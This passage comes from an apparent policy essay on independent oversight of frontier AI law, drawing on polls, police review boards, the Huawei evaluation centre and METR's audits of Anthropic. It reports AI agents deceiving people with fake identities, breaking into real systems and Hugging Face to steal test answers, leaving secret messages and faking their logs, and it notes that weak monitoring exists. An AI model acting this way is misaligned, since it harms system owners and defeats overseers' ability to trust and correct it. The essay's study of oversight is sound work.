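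Excluding everyone who had worked for a developer would avoid some conflicts, but it would leave a reviewer even more dependent on what developers' staff chose to explain. Anderson accepted a similar conflict in 2016, when he chose GCHQ's former director of technology and engineering to help him question the agency. Academics and staff of government testing bodies would add to the pool of candidates, though some hope to work for developers later, and some depend on a company for research funding or access.

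Testers depend on companies for access too. By May 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all agreed to give CAISI their unreleased models, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes supplied versions with fewer safeguards so that testers could look for national security risks. All of this was voluntary. SecureWorld points out that companies gain from taking part because they help to define what counts as safe, so they would not withdraw lightly. Still, a tester who expects to need a company's next model has a reason to be tactful when assessing its current one, and so would a reviewer who saw company material only by invitation.

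A statute could set rules on conflicts of interest from past employment before anyone applied, including how long ago a candidate must have left a developer, which investments they must sell, and which companies' affairs they must leave to a colleague. Although fixed rules would not stop a reviewer from sympathising with old colleagues, they would make it harder for ministers to ignore one candidate's connections and treat another's as disqualifying because of a quarrel with the company concerned.

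## Whether independent review earns public trust

A reviewer could avoid every kind of capture and still fail to earn the public's trust. British ministers have hoped since the 1970s that independent review would reassure people, but reassurance is only worth having if it is warranted. People who mistake a captured reviewer for an independent one will trust its approval too much.

How much trust a reviewer deserves depends on how often its verdicts are right. Surveys can measure only how much people trust it, and most surveys on AI oversight don't measure that.

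### Where the 89% comes from

The figure British campaigners quote most often comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. In late 2025 it polled a nationally representative sample of 1,928 UK adults. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and 1% said it was "not at all" important.

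Other versions of the finding go a little further. The institute's press release, reprinted in Mr Branding's blog post *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), described the 89% as support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers". *Public support independent AI regulation*, in the trade magazine CIR Magazine, used similar wording. Holmes (2026), a member of the House of Lords whose proposed AI bill would create an independent regulator, cited the finding as support for one.

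The public probably wants enforcement. In the same poll, 89% also wanted government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful AI tools, and 82% wanted mandatory safety testing. But people can think independent regulation is important without supporting any particular regulator, and they can agree with a poll question without giving anything up.

An earlier survey shows how much the answers depend on the question. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* dates it to November 2024, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) gives the sample as 3,513 UK residents. Researchers asked who should be most responsible for making sure people use AI safely. The full results, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), show that 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose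 the companies developing AI, so respondents could evidently pick more than one answer. People aged 18 to 44 leaned towards the companies, and those over 55 towards the regulator.

Another option, an independent oversight committee with citizen involvement, sounds closer to a reviewer. In Northern Ireland 48% chose it, a higher share than in the other nations, so its UK-wide share must have been lower than those of both the regulator and the companies.

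None of these questions was about a reviewer. In the 2024 survey, 88% thought it important that government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. A reviewer could only recommend stopping it, and many people who want a regulator might see a reviewer as a poor substitute.

### Wanting a body and trusting it

Newer polls also show support for stronger oversight. In a YouGov poll of 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, 78% wanted AISI or a similar body to have real powers to make AI systems safe, according to Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*.

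Two American polls from October 2026 show the difference between wanting an AI regulator and trusting it. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harris survey for a Harvard research centre wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In the survey described in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans picked the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI.

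| Trusted to regulate AI | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the UN | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

The two samples may differ, but much of the gap between 74% and 33% probably comes from differences between the questions. Someone may want an agency because the alternative is no regulation, and still not count it among the three bodies they trust most.

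The 48% for independent experts is the most encouraging of these results for a reviewer, but about half of the respondents left them out of their three choices. The experts in the question were also hypothetical, whereas a real reviewer would have a past career and would owe the job to a particular minister or president.

Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of American and British opinion research, found that people trust neither technology companies nor governments to implement regulation effectively on their own. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's late 2025 poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Some of that suspicion would presumably extend to any reviewer the government appointed.

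### An experiment with police review boards

Experiments can test whether an oversight body changes trust, rather than whether people want one. *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on civilian review boards, which investigate alleged misconduct by American police officers. It describes the existing evidence that such boards improve trust as limited. But the boards are popular, with earlier research finding that 68% of Americans favoured a moderate version and 60% a robust one.

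In August 2024, the researchers gave 2,503 American adults a short account of an officer who had sworn at someone, used a taser or fired a gun while trying to serve an arrest warrant. The police chief announced that the officer had acted appropriately or inappropriately. In four of the six versions, a civilian board had also investigated, and agreed or disagreed with the chief. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted that the investigation had been fair, and that the chief and the board would make fair decisions in future.

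Adding a board raised trust in the investigation by 0.027 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error rules out an average gain of much more than a tenth of a point. But the board agreed with the chief in only half the cases averaged here, and one that usually agreed might do better. The board's effect on trust in the chief depended heavily on whether the two agreed.

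| Chief's finding | Board's finding | Trust in the chief, compared with the same finding and no board |
|---|---|---|
| No misconduct | No misconduct | Up 0.12, not statistically significant |
| Misconduct | Misconduct | No significant change |
| No misconduct | Misconduct | Down 0.35 |
| Misconduct | No misconduct | Down 0.41 |

This resembles the worked example in the theoretical case, where suspicion of capture weakens a reviewer's praise more than its criticism. Participants also trusted the board less when it seemed too lenient. Their trust in it was 0.38 points lower when it cleared an officer whom the chief had found at fault than when both found misconduct.

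The results are less encouraging when broken down by party. When the board found misconduct and the chief did not, 69% of Democrats agreed with the board and 61% of Republicans agreed with the chief. When the chief found misconduct and the board did not, Democrats tended to side with the chief and Republicans with the board. People seem to have judged the institutions largely by whether they liked the outcome. In the Navigator Research poll, majorities of both parties wanted more regulation of AI, but that agreement might not survive a reviewer's first finding on a divisive case.

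The board's presence did increase trust in the investigation among people who strongly disliked the police, who are often the people reformers most want to reach. An AI reviewer might similarly reassure some of those who most distrust the government or developers, but make little difference to anyone else.

The experiment measured changes in trust but not whether they were deserved, and participants never learned whether the officer had acted properly. If the chief and the board contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, so it is reasonable to trust the chief less. Schiff and colleagues conclude that boards are a net liability if a main purpose is to strengthen police legitimacy. But a legislator who wanted to know which chiefs were too lenient might consider the same loss of trust a success.

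Whether boards deserve trust depends partly on whether they improve policing. Schiff and colleagues cite one study that found no significant change in killings by officers or racial disparities in enforcement after major cities adopted boards, and another that found no link between boards and arrests, crime or use of force. If boards change police behavior so little, the public is right not to trust the police more for having one.

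Even this sort of evidence is scarce for AI. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the British government lacked ways to measure whether its oversight of AI in public services was working (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*).

The board that participants read about in the experiment ruled on one officer and gave no reasons, whereas a reviewer examines a whole law, explains the findings at length, and may build up a reputation over several years. The experiment is a reason not to assume that independence alone will produce trust, but it did not test the effect of a detailed public report.

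### Disclosure after Snowden

Anderson thinks disclosure can have a large effect. The police and people in intelligence circles welcomed his 2015 report on surveillance law, *A Question of Trust*, and so did The Guardian, which had played a leading part in publicising Edward Snowden's revelations.

He had tried to involve both camps. His small team, which included a retired security official and a human rights barrister, argued over his proposals before anyone else saw them. He let trusted people from campaign groups and the Bar read selected chapters before publication. The Foreign Office organised a conference in a remote country house, where he watched a former GCHQ engineer and a prominent privacy advocate get on well over dinner and realised that the two sides had some common ground.

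Anderson thought the hostility between privacy campaigners and the agencies' defenders came from a lack of reliable public knowledge about what the agencies could do. The campaigners accused the agencies of deceit and snooping, and the defenders accused the campaigners of failing to appreciate the security forces. The government disclosed much more about the agencies' powers when it published its draft surveillance bill, and Anderson found transparency "a remarkably powerful solvent" of the mistrust. People still sometimes called the powers Orwellian, but serious commentators had begun asking what the operational case was for one power, or why another lacked a safeguard.

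This is a former reviewer's account of how officials, journalists and campaigners behaved. It does not measure public trust, and much of the disclosure came from the government, although Anderson had called for it. He describes critics who went on questioning the powers, which is not quite a rise in trust. But their questions became more specific, and officials could answer them with evidence. That would help the public decide how much trust the agencies deserved, even if overall trust never rose.

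### The Prevent review

Prevent, the British programme that aims to stop people from being drawn into terrorism, has placed a legal duty on schools, councils and other public bodies since 2015. Anderson had no formal remit to review it, but by the end of his term Parliament and Muslim communities were raising it with him far more often than the harsher terrorism laws. He attributed this partly to the 2011 repeal of a power to stop and search people without suspicion, and to the reform and declining use of port powers. If he was right, cutting back those powers improved trust in a way that reviewers' approval had not.

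Anderson thought an independent review of Prevent could have identified any excesses and dispelled some of the "hostile mythology" around it. Parliament required one in 2019, and the government chose Lord Carlile, the former UK terrorism reviewer. The human rights group Rights Watch (UK) challenged his appointment in court because he had publicly supported Prevent, and he withdrew that December.

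In January 2021 the government appointed William Shawcross, a writer and former chair of the Charity Commission, to replace him. Many human rights and Muslim organisations, including Amnesty International and Liberty, boycotted the review. They objected to his past remarks about Islam and expected him to endorse the programme. Ministers stood by him and said the review would be independent and based on evidence.

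Shawcross reported in February 2023. He supported Prevent in principle but thought it paid too little attention to Islamist extremism. The government accepted all 34 of his recommendations, but the review did little to win over Prevent's organised critics. Amnesty, for example, dismissed the report as prejudiced.

A boycott shows the views of organisations, not those of the wider public or even of all British Muslims. Some of these groups had opposed Prevent for years and might have rejected a favourable report from anyone. But the choice of reviewers gave them an objection that people with no strong view of Prevent could share. The boycott may also have made the report less reliable, because groups that had dealt with families affected by Prevent did not give evidence. A reviewer of AI law could lose evidence in the same way if safety researchers or former employees of developers thought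 the appointment was partisan.

The government appointed Anderson too, but when he took on the surveillance review in 2014, Labour's shadow home secretary, Yvette Cooper, told him she had pressed for his appointment.

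## What outsiders can examine inside technology companies

Anderson could investigate GCHQ because the evidence was in government buildings and ministers could tell officials to show it to him. A reviewer of frontier AI law would also need evidence that developers treat as trade secrets, and nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese.

Terrorism review is therefore an imperfect precedent. Britain's examination of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, is a closer one for the part of the job that involves companies.

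### The Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei had agreed with the government that the centre would check the Huawei equipment in British phone networks for security flaws. Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre, which agreed its annual budget with Huawei. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018, and they needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Security teams from the government and from Huawei's head office had both approved the building, so it could hold Huawei's source code, which companies usually guard closely.

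From 2014, an Oversight Board supervised the centre and reported on it every year to the National Security Adviser. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. If members disagreed, GCHQ had the final say.

Each year the board also commissioned vetted auditors from Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's head office was not interfering with the centre. They looked at the centre's budget, recruitment, purchasing, choice of products to examine, and reporting. They had no major concerns, and their one formal finding in January 2019 was that head office sometimes missed its deadlines for answering requests (30 days for source code and 12 weeks for hardware). But the board had agreed that the audit would not cover the quality of the centre's technical work, or whether the whole arrangement was appropriate.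 A clean audit was good evidence that head office was not steering the centre, but much weaker evidence that the centre could see everything it needed.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) explains that Huawei had extracted only a subset of its source code to send to the centre in Banbury. Huawei sent everything again by the end of 2017, and all the new packages contained more code. The omission may have been innocent, but for some time the centre had been inspecting only part of the product.

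### Whether the inspected code was the code in use

Telephone equipment runs "binaries", files of machine instructions that engineers build from source code. To be sure that the source code it had inspected matched the software in British networks, the centre needed to build each product from that code and get a binary equivalent to the one Huawei had shipped.

The centre inspecting Huawei's code could not confirm that British networks ran the same code, because Huawei's own engineers could not reliably get a consistent result when they built the same product twice. Huawei and the centre tried to fix this for four products. By July 2018 they had succeeded with one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version at the time. In 2019, more than eight years after the centre opened, the NCSC still could not be confident that the code under inspection was "precisely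 that used to build the binaries running in the UK networks".

The board's published verdicts became more negative as these problems emerged. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board said that any risks to national security from Huawei's role had been "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 it could give only "limited assurance" of this. In 2019 it repeated the limited assurance and added that Huawei had made no material progress on the previous year's problems. The centre had evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board called this "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) recorded that work on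 matching code to binaries had progressed in line with expectations during 2020, but found no overall improvement towards the quality the NCSC expected.

A reviewer of frontier AI law would face a version of the same problem. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A digital fingerprint can show fairly easily whether two sets of weights are identical. This is simpler than rebuilding Huawei's software, provided that someone trustworthy takes the fingerprint on the servers the public uses. But a model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, its filters and the tools it can use, and a developer can change all of these without changing the weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such changes can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks.

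### What the Huawei reports changed

The reports' most useful effect was probably to give the phone companies detailed knowledge of the flaws in equipment they had already installed. They also had readers abroad. In *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the law firm Skadden called the 2019 report the most detailed public statement by any national government of concern about vulnerabilities in Huawei's products, and thought it strengthened the American case against the company. Caixin Global's *Huawei Risks Come from Poor Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (2019) noted that the report called into question British officials' reported belief, weeks earlier, that they could manage the risks.

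The reports' effect on government policy is less clear. The board had no remit to influence what phone companies bought. In January 2020, ten months after its second critical report, the government still decided to let Huawei supply part of Britain's 5G networks. It reversed that decision in July, after new American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips. Like Anderson's recommendations, the reports seem to have had the most effect when someone powerful already wanted a change.

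Many politicians worried most about whether Beijing could put pressure on Huawei. IT World Canada observed that the board, as usual, did not deal with those allegations. The centre could look for flaws in software, but source code could not reveal what the Chinese government might demand in future. Similarly, a test of a model cannot show whether its developer will keep its safety promises when a competitor is about to overtake it.

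Huawei's response to the 2019 report was an unusually clear case of the veil effect, because the company defended itself with a report that had just severely criticised it. According to Huawei (2019), its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed that the report confirmed there were no "backdoors" in the company's technology. The NCSC had said only that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It could not rule out backdoors in the software in use, because it could not be sure that the centre had inspected that software.

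Still, company funding does not always produce a lenient verdict. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and had a seat on the board, yet the board agreed unanimously on findings that embarrassed the company. The most likely reasons are that the government controlled the vetting and had the casting vote, and that Huawei wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain. A frontier AI developer in Britain would be in a stronger position than Huawei, because the government wants early access to the developer's models.

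### AISI, CAISI and the classified tests

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States both test unreleased models, but only with the developers' agreement. This doesn't prevent them from publishing bad news. In 2026 AISI reported an incident during its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the model had created fake identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. AISI said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. The incident was awkward for both AISI and Anthropic, so its publication is a point in favour of the voluntary system.

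The American arrangements have become less open. Within days of Executive Order 14409, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order's framework gives the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The public knows that the tests concern hacking ability, but not what score brings a model under the framework, when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when the time runs out. The government has not published its criteria for choosing the approximately 100 organisations that have early access to the models.

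Participation is voluntary, but De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, thinks developers probably take part because they would be worse off if they resisted. In the eight weeks after the order, a separate export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group two weeks before releasing it to the general public. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

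If that is right, an officially voluntary scheme has become close to licensing. Developers know whether they felt free to refuse, but they may not want to discuss it publicly while another of their models is awaiting approval. A reviewer with access to both the developers and the government could compare the dates of each submission, request and release, and report how often the government had delayed a model and why.

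Much of this need not be secret. De Mooy points out that the American government has for decades published which encryption strengths and processor speeds its export controls cover, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes doing the same for AI, with yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Knowing how many models the NSA examined in a year would help a hacker very little.

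### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has had some of the deepest access of any outside group that publishes its findings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside those companies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the dangers of automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to change the public version.

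In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report. It covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as well as automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons (*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, LessWrong). Three METR researchers read Anthropic's internal version of the report and in October published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

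The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report admitted many mistakes, and the blogger thezvi lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. But without the omitted examples, even a careful reader would have come away with too favourable an impression and had no way to correct it.

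Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples. Someone could learn how to evade monitoring from a description of how it failed, so the evidence least flattering to a developer will often be the riskiest to publish. If so, even an honest developer's public report will tend to make its safeguards look better than they are. This is perhaps the best argument for letting an outsider read the full version.

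The review relied entirely on Anthropic's own document, so METR could not test the monitoring that the document described. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and another group, Redwood Research, went further in one respect by looking for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its internal agents, and they found some. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but that METR has not verified this.

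### Employee-like access and redacted evidence

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six people received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could no longer veto publication of METR's conclusions but kept the right to redact sensitive information.

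For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have been surprising.

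Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

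Access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. The public Risk Report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. Neither version was false, but someone who read only the public one would probably have imagined a smaller number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supported Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. It also said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

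METR was frank about the weaknesses of its position. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic could decline individual requests, so METR could report the cancellation but not complete the check. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Theories of capture describe these pressures, and readers can take them into account because METR disclosed them.

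An outside reviewer can also help before reading anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. While preparing records for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The episode supports the idea that people check files more carefully when someone else is about to read them.

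### Levels of audit and the powers of verifiers

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026. At the second level, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither the third level nor the fourth is feasible yet.

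METR's work at Anthropic since August has probably gone beyond the lowest level, given the interviews and internal data. But it would be hard to say it had reached the second level while the company could cancel a check of its computing power, which is one of the things the paper recommends that auditors see.

To protect trade secrets, the paper suggests that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, or that an AI system could summarise it for them. The Huawei centre shows that a company will sometimes let vetted outsiders work with its most valuable code. AI developers may have more to fear, though, because an idea that makes training much cheaper might fit in a sentence, while nobody can memorise millions of lines of code. A reviewer who learned such an idea would still know it after moving to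 a competitor. The paper therefore recommends a waiting period for anyone moving from auditing to industry or from industry to auditing.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would give its licensed verifiers stronger rights than METR has had. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, verifiers could access unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time", and developers that broke the rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

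| Examiner | What it can see | Can the company refuse? | Who controls what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei centre | Source code and equipment | Yes, at some risk to its British sales | The Oversight Board, after hearing Huawei on commercial secrets |
| METR, October 2026 review | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Yes | METR, subject to a veto that Anthropic did not use |
| METR, November 2026 assessment | Internal data and staff interviews | Yes, request by request | METR for conclusions, Anthropic for confidential evidence |
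| Testers under Executive Order 14409 | Models, up to 30 days before release | In law, yes | The US government |
| Verifier under the FRONTIER Act bill | Unredacted materials and records at any time | No | Developers publish a redacted compliance audit, but the summary lists no duty to publish the verifier's assessment |

Verifiers with these powers might still be scarce or too friendly to the developers that hire them. ARI argues that no healthy market for verification exists, and that government examiners should do the work first. It would model their work on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. If private verifiers became good enough, each developer would choose one and the government would assign another, which would make it harder to shop for a lenient one. But permanent supervision has its own dangers, including that examiners may come to share the industry's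 outlook, as Kwak described among financial regulators.

### Examining the testers

An independent reviewer with a few staff could not do this technical work. The Huawei centre needed 38 people to examine one company's products, and they still could not match the code to the equipment. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year's work for one person. A reviewer who tried to test every frontier model would do it badly and mostly repeat what AISI, CAISI or a verifier had already done.

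The reviewer could add more by examining the testers. The Huawei board did something like this, since it supervised the centre rather than inspecting equipment. But the NCSC helped to run the scheme, supplied the board's chair and wrote the technical part of its report. In 2019 the NCSC told the board that the scheme was still the best way to manage the risk, and that finding so many problems showed the scheme was "working properly". Both claims may have been right, but an outsider might have asked why it had taken so many years to discover that the centre was inspecting incomplete code, and whether the government should have let phone companies keep buying the equipment in the meantime.

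For frontier AI, the reviewer could ask whether testers had examined the same system that the public later used, which of their requests a developer had declined, and how officials responded to a worrying result. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had dropped the check on computing power, but a reviewer could ask both sides why. The reviewer could also read the redacted passages of METR's assessment and say whether they contained commercial secrets. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and METR has its future access to consider. A reviewer with a legal right to the material would have less reason to be tactful.

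Someone who saw several developers' agreements with testers could also compare them. If three companies let testers see how they divide their computing power and a fourth refuses, citing trade secrets, the refusal is harder to justify. Each agreement is separate and mostly private, so nobody outside can compare them.

Some of the most useful findings would be about the law rather than any model. A law might give verifiers full access to the largest developers while a smaller company trains an equally dangerous model. Officials might receive a warning within 72 hours and then take three months to act on it. Someone testing models would have no particular reason to notice either problem.

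### Compulsion and early access

The British business secretary objects to a testing law because Britain might lose its early access to the best models. Even a developer that kept selling in Britain could do only what the law required, giving AISI the model and the specified documents on the due date but no longer letting its engineers answer questions informally. Hall had a similar worry about what officials would do if written powers replaced custom.

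The Huawei case gives some reason to doubt that companies leave when scrutiny hurts them. Huawei was still cooperating in 2019, after a year in which the board had publicly downgraded the assurance it gave. However, Huawei had negotiated the arrangement, which no statute imposed, and it depended more on British buyers than an American AI developer does.

American developers seem willing to accept some legal duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. Companies that signed a White House accord in 2026 also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic noted when it announced METR's new access. A British law requiring them to do what they have already promised at home would be a fairly small burden. But it would lack one possible benefit of a federal law, which might spare them a separate set of rules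 in every state.

The fear is most reasonable about a broad power to demand models or stop their release. It is weaker about a right to read what developers have already given AISI, together with AISI's notes and its correspondence with them. That right would add one more vetted reader and require nothing new from the developer. A company that left because of it would be giving up a relationship it values to avoid a check on how the British government used its information. The drawback is that the reviewer would see only what the developer had chosen to show. If Anthropic had withheld its monitoring failures from AISI, for example, the reviewer would not find them.

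A wider right to enter developers' offices and question their staff would fix this, but Britain could enforce it only against companies with people or business in the country. Even a willing company might be unable to comply. If the NSA had classified a test result, or an American export control order covered the model, the developer would need the US government's permission before showing anything to a British reviewer.

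## How an AI reviewer would work, and where it would be likely to fail

Suppose California created an independent reviewer of frontier AI law who started work on 1 January 2027, with a legal right to read the state's files and developers' records. No such office exists, and the reviewer's actions below are invented, but the law and the past incidents are real.

The reviewer starts with SB 53's requirement that developers report critical safety incidents. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Mission Local reported that in August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

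### Choosing the question

The reviewer would ask whether developers reported every incident the law covers, and whether the law covers the incidents officials need to know about. It would leave the safety of individual models to the testers.

The second question comes from an incident in July 2026. Agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

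*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why that might be correct. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought all three conditions were uncertain and the last was the hardest to meet.

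They were writing in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This probably makes the deception condition easier to meet, though not the one on catastrophic risk. The reviewer would ask officials whether they had looked at the question again.

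A narrow definition also defeats the purpose of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI's risks for later policy. If developers aren't required to report anything, they can all comply fully without the state learning anything.

### Obtaining the records

In January the reviewer writes to each developer asking it to keep its logs. The incident-reporting section of SB 53 does not require developers to preserve them, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers must keep.

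The filed reports are the easiest records to get. According to the statute on Counsel Stack, each report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. State law exempts the reports from public records requests, and even legislators' copies may be redacted to protect trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Large developers also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, through a channel that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. The reviewer can probably read all of this in a few days.

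Developers' internal records will take longer to obtain. The reviewer needs automated alerts, security tickets, messages from worried staff, and notes of who decided whether an event needed a report. Public databases can't replace these records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that such databases rely mostly on news articles and lack the activity logs and system details that developers hold.

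Some companies will have better records than others, so the reviewer should expect a tidy register at one and scattered chat threads at another. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published OpenAI's description of its formal response plans, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff, but found no information about an incident-reporting framework at Google DeepMind. DeepMind may still have one.

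### Why the sample must come from internal logs

The reviewer could check every filed report against the developer's records to see whether it was accurate and arrived within the 15-day limit. But this check would miss incidents that nobody reported. To find those, the reviewer has to start from records that exist whether or not anyone filed a report.

American hospitals provide the best precedent. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) looked for signs of harm in the medical records of 770 randomly selected Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 (*Adverse Events in Hospitals*). It then looked for the harmful events in the hospitals' own reporting systems and found that hospitals had failed to capture half of them (*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*). In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, according to a trade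 summary (Open Minds, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*).

Even when hospitals captured an event, they often did not report it externally. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 captured events. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported five. Someone who read only the filed reports would have missed the other ten, as well as the events that the hospitals had never captured.

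A developer's incident register is the equivalent of a hospital's reporting system, so it may have similar gaps. The reviewer should therefore sample alerts, tickets and staff messages before anyone at the company decides which of them count as incidents.

### The arithmetic of sampling

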